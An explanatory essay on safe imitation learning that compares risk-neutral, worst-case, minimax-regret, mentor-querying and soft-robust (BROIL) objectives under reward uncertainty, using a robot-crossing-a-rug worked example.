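# Caution and aggression in safe imitation learning: what worst-case optimisation costs and what ignoring risk costs

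## Learning a task from demonstrations when the goal stays uncertain

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, from demonstrations of a task instead of a hand-written objective. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians, and although both were competent drivers, they doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors. Demonstrating the task is easier, but a demonstration covers only the situations that came up while somebody was demonstrating. The agent will eventually meet a different situation and have to act without being sure what its demonstrator wanted.

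Researchers disagree about how cautious an imitation learner should be when its goal is uncertain. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argued in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that ignoring the risk of a mistaken objective can lead to "overly aggressive and unsafe policies", while planning against the worst possible objective can lead to "overly conservative policies that perform poorly in practice". They gave two examples with the same kind of uncertainty but different stakes. In the first, an autonomous car detects an unfamiliar object in the road ahead. A wrong guess could be catastrophic, so the car should treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. In the second, a domestic robot is vacuuming and comes to a floor pattern it has never seen. A wrong guess there would do much less harm, so the robot can give less weight to side effects.

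### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process. The process has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action in each state. A reward function scores states and actions. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the scores over time, with later scores counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When chance affects the return, researchers use the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

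A robot is at the edge of a patterned rug, with its charging dock on the far side. It can cross the rug in one move or go round in three moves over tile. Each move over tile scores −1, the move over the rug scores w, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going round returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and crossing returns w, so the two routes are equally good when w = −2.71. The robot should cross if the owner barely minds wheels on the rug (w = −1) but go round if the rug is an heirloom (w = −10).

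### Copying the actions or inferring the objective

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names two primary approaches to imitation learning. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then computes a policy that performs well under that function.

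Cloning is simple, but it gives the agent little guidance in unfamiliar states. One wrong action can lead to a state the demonstrations never covered, where further errors are likely. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, cite earlier work showing that the resulting shortfall in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. A reward function generalises better to unfamiliar states. If the agent has learned that collisions are bad and slowness is mildly bad, it can rank its options on a road that nobody demonstrated. However, the agent must infer the reward function from the demonstrations, and more than one may fit them.

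### Why many objectives fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the owner steers the robot round the rug. Every w below −2.71 explains that choice equally well, including −3, −10 and −1,000. A reward function that scores everything at zero also explains it, because all actions then tie for best. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Random transitions add to the ambiguity. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state. The action chosen there leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3, so the demonstrator may value any of the three.

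More data does not cure this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an observer with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, for a demonstrator who picks better actions more often without always picking the best. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers in it. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and still find a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly:

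f(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E(v(s′)),

where π is the policy, s′ is the next state and τ measures how random the demonstrator is. Watching the same demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, would settle the reward up to a constant. An imitation learner rarely has that luxury.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. The v terms are an instance of "potential shaping", which adds a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. These cancel along any path except at its ends. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping, combined with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, amounts exactly to rescaling the return and adding a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement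 Learning* (2026) proves that, apart from shaping, behaviour in a fixed environment leaves open only the reward in places the demonstrator never goes. This is the harmful ambiguity. Real demonstrations are few, so there are many such places, including the object in the road and the new floor pattern.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidate reward functions and attaching a probability to each. The agent starts from a prior P(R), its probabilities before seeing anything, and updates by Bayes' theorem on the demonstrations D:

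P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The result is the posterior over rewards. Computing it takes a model of how a person with objective R would act, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally under R, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β represents confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the model demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The Boltzmann model is a convention, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts it while noting that other models of the demonstrator fit the same framework but give a different likelihood.

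The rug example shows how β affects what the agent learns from a demonstration. Suppose the agent thinks w = −1 and w = −5 are equally likely, and β is 1. An owner would go round the rug with probability 0.15 if w = −1 and 0.91 if w = −5. After seeing the owner go round once, the agent should give w = −5 a probability of 0.86. With β = 0.1, the same demonstration raises that probability only to 0.55, because such an unreliable demonstrator might have gone round for no reason.

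Owners with w = −10 and w = −50 would both go round the rug more than 99.9% of the time, so even a hundred demonstrations shift the odds between the two by only about 7%. Demonstrations of avoidance can rule out a harmless rug, but they give almost no information about how harmful the rug is, so the agent relies on its prior for that. This matters because a cautious policy depends on how bad the bad cases are.

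With more than a handful of candidate reward functions, nobody can write out the full posterior, so Bayesian IRL samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts at some reward function and proposes a random neighbour. It moves there if the neighbour is more probable given the demonstrations. If the neighbour is less probable, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The rule uses only ratios, so the algorithm doesn't need the hard-to-compute constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Brown and colleagues set β to 10, discarded the first 500 steps and then kept every fifth.

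Each proposed reward function needs its own Q values, and computing them normally means solving the whole decision problem again. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), researchers had therefore typically limited Bayesian IRL to small problems whose rewards combine a few hand-made features.

### Linear rewards and feature counts

Those combinations are usually linear. The designer picks features of the situation, such as "on tile" or "on rug", and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are then all that the agent has to infer. A policy's feature counts are the discounted number of times it is expected to meet each feature. In the example, going round has counts of 2.71 for tile and 0 for rug, and crossing has 0 and 1. Multiply each count by its weight, add up, and the result is the return:

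return = w · μ,

with w the list of weights and μ the list of counts.

So a policy affects its return only through its feature counts. Abbeel and Ng showed that if an agent's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return lies within ε of the demonstrator's under every weight vector of length at most one. The agent can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without learning what the demonstrator wanted, provided that the features capture the task and the agent can match the counts.

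Because the expected return w · μ is linear in w, its average over the posterior equals the mean w times μ. A policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected return averaged over the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. An agent can compute this risk-neutral policy by treating the mean reward function as certain.

### Risk from ignorance and risk from chance

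The robot on the rug faces two kinds of risk. It may not know how much the owner minds. This is epistemic risk, which comes from ignorance of the true reward or of how the world works, and the right evidence would reduce it. The robot's wheels may also slip on the tile one time in ten. This is aleatoric risk, which comes from chance and remains even when the agent knows the exact odds.

Brown and colleagues address epistemic risk, which here means uncertainty about the true reward function. They compute a policy's expected return under each candidate reward function, then examine the spread of those returns. Each expected return already averages over chance events such as slipping wheels, so a policy can score as perfectly safe by this measure and still do terribly on a given day through bad luck. Earlier risk-sensitive imitation methods, which assume a risk-averse demonstrator and try to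 match that aversion, mostly deal with the risk from chance events.

### Four ways to score a policy

Suppose now that all the demonstrations took place in another room. The robot has learned that tile costs 1 a move, and it knows little about rugs. Ten equally likely reward functions from its posterior give these returns for crossing:

−12, −4, −2, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1

Going round returns −2.71 under all ten. There are at least four ways to boil the list down to one number.

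The expected value is the plain average, −2, and the worst case is the lowest number, −12. A worst-case, or maxmin, policy is one whose lowest number is as high as possible. That number depends on the admissible set, which contains the reward functions an imagined adversary may choose from. If the designer admitted a function with the rug at −1,000, the worst case would be −1,000, however improbable that function was.

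The value at risk at level α is the largest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. At α = 0.8, the policy must reach or exceed that return in eight of the ten outcomes, so the value at risk is −2. It does not depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are. If the −12 were −1,200, the value at risk would still be −2. Brown and colleagues point out that it is also very hard to optimise.

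Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst 1 − α share of probability. At α = 0.8 it averages the two lowest returns, −12 and −4, and comes to −8. For a list of separate values like this one the general formula is

CVaR_α(X) = the maximum over σ of σ − E(max(0, σ − X)) / (1 − α).

Setting σ to the value at risk, −2, gives shortfalls of 10 and 2 for the two lowest returns and zero for the rest. The average shortfall over all ten returns is 1.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6, and −2 − 6 = −8. The textbook shortcut of averaging every return at or below the value at risk works only for continuous distributions. Here it would wrongly include the third-lowest return and give −6.

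| Measure | Crossing the rug | Going round | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −2 | −2.71 | Cross |
| Value at risk, α = 0.8 | −2 | −2.71 | Cross |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | −8 | −2.71 | Go round |
| Worst case | −12 | −2.71 | Go round |

The level α sets how much of the lower tail CVaR includes. At α = 0, CVaR is the expected value. At α = 0.9, with ten returns, CVaR includes only the lowest, so it equals the worst case. Brown and colleagues proposed their own compromise, the soft-robust objective, which is a weighted average of expected value and CVaR.

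### What "aggressive" and "conservative" mean

An aggressive policy acts on the favourable reading of an uncertain situation. Crossing the rug is aggressive. It beats going round under eight of the ten reward functions but loses by more than 9 under the worst one. A conservative policy gives up return to avoid unlikely harm. Going round is conservative and gives up 0.71 of return on average. Whether that is too much depends on whether −12 stands for a scuffed rug or an injured person. Brown and colleagues give examples where caution is plainly absurd: a robot that refuses ever to touch a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway.

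A risk-neutral policy "ignores risk" only in the sense that it ignores the spread of returns around the average. It still counts harm. If the lowest return in the list were −22 instead of −12, the average return of crossing would fall to −3 and the risk-neutral robot would go round too. A risk-neutral car would likewise brake for the strange object, as long as its posterior included the possible disaster at roughly its true size and probability.

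That condition is hard to meet. Demonstrations of avoiding something provide little information about how bad it is, and common practice can remove what information there is. Brown and colleagues, following earlier work, rescale every sampled weight vector to length one because scaling a reward function does not change its optimal policy. However, rescaling does change the average across reward functions. A hypothesis that the new floor is catastrophic then counts no more in that average than a hypothesis that it is merely the worst thing in the house.

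## The theoretical case against each extreme, and the defence of each

### Averaging keeps the mean and loses the tail

Because returns are linear in the reward weights, a risk-neutral agent uses only the mean of its posterior. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore give it the same policy, however much their tails differ. Suppose each move on tile scores −1, as before, and the robot knows that the rug in one house scores exactly −2. In a second house, the rug scores 0 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01. The mean is −2 in both houses and going round returns −2.71, so the robot crosses both rugs. Crossing is certainly the better choice in the first house, but in the second it carries a 1% chance of doing about 197 worse than going round.

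Richer features don't avoid the averaging. Brown and colleagues also write the reward as a list with a separate entry for every action in every state. The return is then the sum of each entry times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. This sum is still linear in the entries, so the averaging works the same way for any reward function over states and actions, even one that a neural network computes.

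The mean can be strikingly uninformative about unfamiliar places. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives the average of all the reward functions under which a given demonstrator acts optimally, using a prior chosen to make the calculation tractable. Up to rescaling, the average reward is:

- 1 for the demonstrator's action in a state the demonstrator visits,
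- 0 for any other action in such a state,
- 1/A for every action in a state the demonstrator never visits, where A is the number of actions.

Some of the reward functions in that average assign an unvisited state a very low reward and others a very high one, but these differences are lost in the average. An agent that optimises this average will take the shortest route from an unfamiliar state back to familiar ones, whatever lies in between. If the dock were familiar and the floor around it were not, the robot would cross the rug, because crossing takes one move and going round takes three.

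### When maximising the average is right

The defence of risk neutrality is that a correct reward function already includes how much people mind a disaster. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. If the rewards are that utility, an extra penalty for risk counts the same harm twice. A designer who wants the robot to go round in the second house should score the bad case below −271, because going round then has the higher average.

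This argument is correct on its own terms. A weaker one is that an agent that takes many small gambles with good odds should come out ahead. That holds for slipping wheels, where the luck is new each time, but not for ignorance of the reward function. The rug in the second house scores either 0 every day or −200 every day, and if it scores −200, a robot that crosses it daily will repeat the same mistake until somebody steps in.

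The main argument assumes that the agent has the right probabilities and penalties, and both are doubtful in imitation learning. In the second house, the robot should cross if the chance of the bad rug is 1% and go round if it is 1.4%. Demonstrations can rarely settle such a small difference, so the choice depends on the prior. Brown and colleagues accept that a good prior may not exist and point to statistical methods that limit the damage from a bad one.

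More cautious objectives also depend on the posterior, although they can be less sensitive to this particular error. Under CVaR at α = 0.95, the average over the worst 5% of probability, going round is the better choice whenever the chance of the bad rug is above about 0.07%, so an estimate of 1% instead of 1.4% would not change the decision.

The scale of the rewards is a deeper problem, because demonstrations do not determine it. In the Boltzmann model, multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the probability of every demonstration unchanged. The designer therefore sets the scale, by choosing β or rescaling each candidate reward function to a standard size.

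That choice can reverse the decision. Suppose two hypotheses about the owner are equally likely. Under the first, the rug is no worse than tile, and under the second it is ten times worse.

| Reward function | Tile | Rug | Going round | Crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | −1 | −1 | −2.71 | −1 | Cross |
| Second hypothesis | −1 | −10 | −2.71 | −10 | Go round |
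| Average of the two | −1 | −5.5 | −2.71 | −5.5 | Go round |
| Average after rescaling each to length one | −0.40 | −0.85 | −1.09 | −0.85 | Cross |

Rescaling doesn't change what is best under either hypothesis, but it shrinks the costs under the second much more than those under the first, so the average now favours crossing. The unscaled average treats a move over tile as a common unit of cost, which is reasonable if both owners mind wasted electricity equally. Someone has to judge whether they do, because the demonstrations can't show it, and the defence of risk neutrality holds only as far as that judgement is right.

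### A game against the reward function

Planning for the worst case avoids both problems because it uses no probabilities and so never averages across hypotheses. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) describes imitation as a game between a learner that picks a policy and an opponent that picks the reward function. The learner maximises its margin over the demonstrator, and the opponent minimises it.

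The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and the opponent may choose any weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The designer must therefore know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters. With μ(π) for the learner's feature counts and μ_E for the demonstrator's, the value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the quantity being minimised is a weighted average of the learner's leads over the demonstrator on the separate features. The opponent minimises it by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest:

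v* = max over π of min over i of (μ_i(π) − μ_E,i).

The learner can always copy the demonstrator, which makes every lead zero, so v* is never negative. If some policy leads on every feature, v* is positive and the learner beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned this game into a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve. Its unknowns are a bound B and the numbers x(s, a), which are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s:

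maximise B, subject to

B ≤ Σ φ_i(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E,i for every feature i,

Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here φ_i(s, a) is the value of feature i, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the transition probabilities. The first constraint keeps B at or below the learner's lead on every feature, so the largest possible B is v*. The second requires visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Every x that meets the constraints corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). In Syed and colleagues' experiments, this method, called linear-programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), ran up to a hundred times faster than the 2007 algorithm.

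Suppose the robot learns from a clumsy owner, who steers it over four tiles and then clips a corner of the rug on the fifth move. The discounted counts are 3.44 for tile and 0.66 for rug. Going round in three moves has counts of 2.71 and 0. If the robot is told that tile and rug are both penalised, going round is better by 0.73 on tile and 0.66 on rug. The robot therefore outperforms its owner by at least 0.66 under every admissible weighting, and no policy can guarantee more.

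Syed and Schapire showed the same effect in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the demonstrator's feature counts, reproduced that rate exactly, while the game-playing learner drove at medium speed with no collisions. A second demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, causing 1.1 per second. The game-playing learner drove just as fast but caused 0.5 per second.

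### Letting the adversary choose the signs

Both successes relied on the designer knowing which features were good and which were bad. Brown and colleagues worked out what happens to LPAL without that knowledge. They let the opponent choose positive or negative weights, as long as the absolute values add up to no more than one. Write d for the gap in feature counts, μ(π) − μ_E. For every admissible w,

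w · d ≥ −Σ |w_i| |d_i| ≥ −max_i |d_i|.

The opponent can reach this lower bound by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, with the opposite sign to the gap. The learner's objective is now to maximise

−max_i |μ_i(π) − μ_E,i|,

which is minus the largest gap in feature counts. This can never exceed zero, and it equals zero only when the learner matches the demonstrator on every feature. The learner can no longer guarantee any improvement, so its best policy only matches the demonstrator.

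With free signs, the robot scores −0.73 for going round and 0 for repeating its owner's clumsy route, so the best it can do is match that route's feature counts, including the clipped corner. Syed and Schapire had already noticed this. They suggested including both a feature and its negative when the feature's sign is unknown, and pointed out that doing this for every feature forces the value of the game to zero.

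Worst-case planning of this kind is conservative in the sense that it follows precedent, even when the precedent is dangerous. Without the information that collisions are bad, the simulated car's worst-case policy would have been to crash as often as its demonstrator did. The timid robot that avoids any new patch of floor comes from a different version of the problem, in which the opponent can choose whether each feature is rewarded or penalised and there is no demonstrator to serve as a baseline. The objective is then minus the largest feature count, so if the spot where the robot stands has no features, staying there for ever is optimal.

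| What the opponent may choose | What the return is compared with | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with known signs | Demonstrator's return | Goes round in three moves |
| Weights with free signs | Demonstrator's return | Matches the clumsy five-move route |
| Weights with free signs | Nothing | Stays where it is |

The admissible set and the point of comparison explain all the differences between these three robots. It makes no difference how well a reward function within the set explains the demonstrations. Under free signs, the worst reward function for going round is one that gives +1 for every move over tile. An owner with that objective would have circled on the tile instead of heading for the dock. A Bayesian robot would therefore give this reward function very little probability, but the adversary can still choose it. LPAL uses the demonstrations only to compute μ_E,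 not to infer which objectives are plausible. Brown and colleagues object that the adversary's choice may therefore completely contradict the demonstrations.

This objection is stronger than the general complaint that worst-case planning is pessimistic. A designer can make the same learner aggressive or cautious by changing the boundaries of the set, even if the evidence stays the same. The obvious fix is to base those boundaries on the evidence.

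### Guarantees that need no prior

The attraction of ignoring probabilities is that a bad prior can do no harm. Syed and Schapire proved that, given enough demonstrations and computation, their learner's return satisfies

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability here concerns only whether the sample of demonstrations happens to be unrepresentative. The bound holds for whichever admissible reward function is the true one, including one that a Bayesian had considered almost impossible.

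The algorithm reaches the bound by playing the game repeatedly. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end it picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout, so its expected return is the average of the policies' expected returns. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

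The theorem asks for a lot of demonstrations. A sufficient number is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if the learner makes no other approximation errors. Take three features and γ = 0.9, so that returns can range from −10 to 10. For a guarantee with ε = 1.5 that holds with 95% probability, the formula gives about 3,830 demonstrations. With thirty features it gives about 5,670. These figures are sufficient and may not be necessary, but they support another of Brown and colleagues' objections to LPAL, which is that it needs very accurate estimates of the demonstrator's feature counts.

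The guarantee also depends on the features. If the best weighted sum of them differs from the true reward by up to ε_R, the bound loosens by 2ε_R / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the per-step reward loosens the bound by 2, a tenth of the whole range. A designer who avoids choosing a prior still has to choose features, and must get their signs right to gain anything over copying.

Syed and Schapire's method also works without a demonstrator, in which case it maximises return under the worst admissible weights. In the highway simulator, a learner given the correct signs of the weights drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road, so optimising for the worst case did not make it too cautious to act.

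### Regret against the best achievable policy

A worst-case planner worries about reward functions under which every policy does badly, although its choice hardly matters there. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, kept the adversary and changed what it maximises. They defined the regret of a policy under a reward function R as

regret(π, R) = (the best return any policy achieves under R) − (the return of π under R).

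The adversary picks the admissible R that maximises the planner's regret, and the planner picks the policy that minimises this maximum. A bad outcome counts as regret only if the planner could have avoided it.

Suppose the robot knows only that the rug's score lies between −4 and 1. The worst return is −4 for crossing and −2.71 for going round, so a worst-case planner never crosses. The greatest regret from crossing is 4 − 2.71 = 1.29, when the rug scores −4. The greatest regret from going round is 1 + 2.71 = 3.71, when the rug scores 1. A planner that minimises its greatest regret therefore crosses. If it may randomise, it does best to cross with probability 0.74, which keeps its expected regret below 0.96 whatever the rug's score.

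The resulting guarantee needs no prior either. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any admissible reward function. LPAL compares the learner with the demonstrator, who may be mediocre, whereas minimax regret compares it with the optimal policy for each reward function.

Minimax regret is still sensitive to the boundaries of the admissible set. If the rug's score could be as low as −12, the regret of crossing would rise to 9.29, and the robot would cross with a probability of only 0.29. Like LPAL, minimax regret also ignores how likely each reward function in the set is. But Regan and Boutilier allow observed behaviour to help define the set, so demonstrations can rule out some reward functions.

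Their experiments compared the two criteria while an agent asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions about individual rewards. In random problems with ten states and five actions, the regret-based agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and its policies lost much less than the worst-case planner's under the true reward. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, its questions covered 12% of the possible state-action pairs, compared with 68% for the worst-case planner. Part of this advantage came from asking better questions, so a learner with a fixed set of demonstrations would not get all of it.

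The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The exact method needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair and was feasible only for small problems. An approximation kept the average error well under 10% in tests on random problems. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, a later paper by Regan and Boutilier, acknowledges that the problem is intractable in theory and concentrates on improving the approximations.

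### Pessimism with a mentor to ask

Another defence is to give a pessimistic agent somebody to ask when it finds no acceptable action, as will sometimes happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent, and also uses probability to limit what the adversary may choose. The agent is a reinforcement learner, so it observes rewards as it acts. It has a prior over "world-models", which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. At each step it ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. A world-model that fits the history badly drops out of the set, which removes the main fault of LPAL.

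Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to a mentor. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and computes the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
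- The rewards that actually occur are always at least some positive amount, so zero is worse than anything the agent really experiences.
- The true world-model and the mentor's true policy each belong to a countable set of candidates, and the agent gives every candidate a positive prior probability.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, under these conditions, any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero with probability 1. The probability of asking the mentor also tends to zero. The agent's pessimism therefore does not keep it below the mentor's level in the long run.

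Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. It adds the assumption that the agent's candidates include every world-model that a program can compute within chosen limits on time and memory. For an event E, let μ_E be a world-model identical to the true one except that every reward is zero once E has happened. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its life:

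P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of that model. The mentor may still cause E. A program must also be able to recognise E within the same memory limit and within the time limit divided by the number of steps so far. The designer need not know what E is or be able to describe it.

The proof relies on μ_E making the same predictions as the truth until E happens, so no evidence before then can favour the truth over μ_E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays in the set of models the agent considers, and under μ_E, causing E is worth zero. The agent will therefore prefer any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

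This result does need a demanding prior. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter note that the designer could raise this prior probability by first letting the mentor act alone for a while. They admit that the method is intractable for all but very simple sets of models, and that the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. They cite Gaskett's (2003) experiments, in which pure worst-case planning did more harm than good.

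This form of pessimism differs from imitation because the agent sees the rewards, whereas an agent that learns only from demonstrations does not. As β tends to 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do tends to zero, provided that a program can recognise such actions within the limits. Among the actions the mentor might take, the agent can still favour the better ones. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. In the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

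*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removed the rewards. Its imitator has a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies and uses only the most probable ones. A policy qualifies if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that policy and all others at least as probable. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any qualifying policy gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

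Suppose two policies qualify at the edge of the rug. One goes round with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1. The other goes round with probability 0.6 and crosses with probability 0.4. The imitator goes round with probability 0.6, crosses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. When the qualifying policies agree, it does not ask.

The only assumption about the demonstrator is that the true policy belongs to a known countable set. The environment can be anything and need never reset, whereas earlier theory had covered only tasks that restart. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of asking tends to zero, in the sense that the average of its cube does. They also proved two results that are conditional on a high-probability event. The first is that the imitator's policy converges to the demonstrator's in the same sense. The second is that if an event would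 be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge.

They tried the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies for the agent. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the requests clients would make in that time, and no client quit.

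This guarantee is limited by how well the demonstrator acts. The imitator learns to act as the demonstrator does, so it gives up the chance of doing better, much as LPAL does with free signs. The demonstrator must also be available to answer queries, often at first and then less and less. A vacuuming robot can wait at the edge of a rug for its owner's reply, but a car approaching an unfamiliar object at speed may have to act before anyone could answer.

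## Objectives between the average and the worst case

An agent with no time to ask for help has to get its caution from the objective it maximises. Brown and colleagues built such an objective from expected value and CVaR. Write ψ(π, R) for the performance of a policy π under a reward function R. Their soft-robust objective is

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

with λ between 0 and 1. Both terms summarise the same list, which has one performance figure for each reward function in the posterior. The first averages the whole list, and the second averages only the lowest 1 − α share of it. The method of maximising this objective is BROIL, after the title of the paper. With λ = 1 it gives the risk-neutral policy, and with λ = 0 it gives the policy with the highest CVaR.

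Brown and colleagues argue that optimising CVaR alone may suit medicine or driving, but that a robot vacuuming office carpets should also be efficient. Even where the stakes are high, CVaR alone leaves out too much. At α = 0.95, it ignores the policy's returns under 95% of the posterior. A robot that maximised only CVaR would therefore give up an enormous gain under that 95% to avoid a slight loss in the other 5%, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

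### A shortcut over uncertain ground

Javed and colleagues, who extended BROIL to policies trained by gradient methods, used a navigation task in which a robot can cut through a grey patch on the way to its goal. They compare the patch to grass that is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The robot's beliefs about its value are:

| Value of the patch | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
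| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Javed and colleagues must mean these values to be added to the reward. Their printed formula subtracts them, which would make −500 a large gain, but their text describes the patch as favourable on average with a small chance of being highly unfavourable.

Suppose the robot receives the patch's value once if it crosses, and a safe detour carries a penalty of 100. The detour and the calculations that follow are illustrative and do not come from Javed and colleagues.

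Crossing has a mean of +5, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. Its worst case is −500, so a worst-case robot takes the detour. A soft-robust robot crosses when

5λ + (1 − λ) × CVaR > −100.

At α = 0.90, the tail contains −500 and −40 in equal parts, which gives a CVaR of −270. The condition becomes 275λ > 170, so the robot crosses once λ exceeds about 0.62. Other levels of α give other switching points:

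| α | What the tail contains | CVaR of crossing | Robot crosses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −500 | −500 | λ > 0.79 |
| 0.90 | −500 and −40 | −270 | λ > 0.62 |
| 0.80 | −500, −40 and half the probability of 0 | −135 | λ > 0.25 |
| 0.50 | −500, −40, 0 and two-thirds of the probability of 40 | −38 | always |

Below α = 0.73 the CVaR of crossing is better than −100. Both terms then favour crossing and λ no longer matters.

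### What λ and α each do

The level α decides which reward functions count as the tail, and λ decides how much extra weight the tail gets. The effect is the same as changing the probabilities and then taking an ordinary average. A reward function outside the tail has its probability multiplied by λ. One that lies wholly inside the tail has its probability multiplied by

λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α).

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, this factor is 10.5, so the robot scores crossing as a risk-neutral robot would if the −500 outcome had a probability of 52.5% instead of 5%. At the switching point, λ = 0.79, the adjusted probability is about 25%.

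How cautious the robot is at a given λ depends on α. With λ = 0.7, it crosses at α = 0.90 but takes the detour at α = 0.95, so reporting only λ does not tell readers how cautious the robot is. Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 does not change the robot's decisions here, because the tail already contains only the worst outcome.

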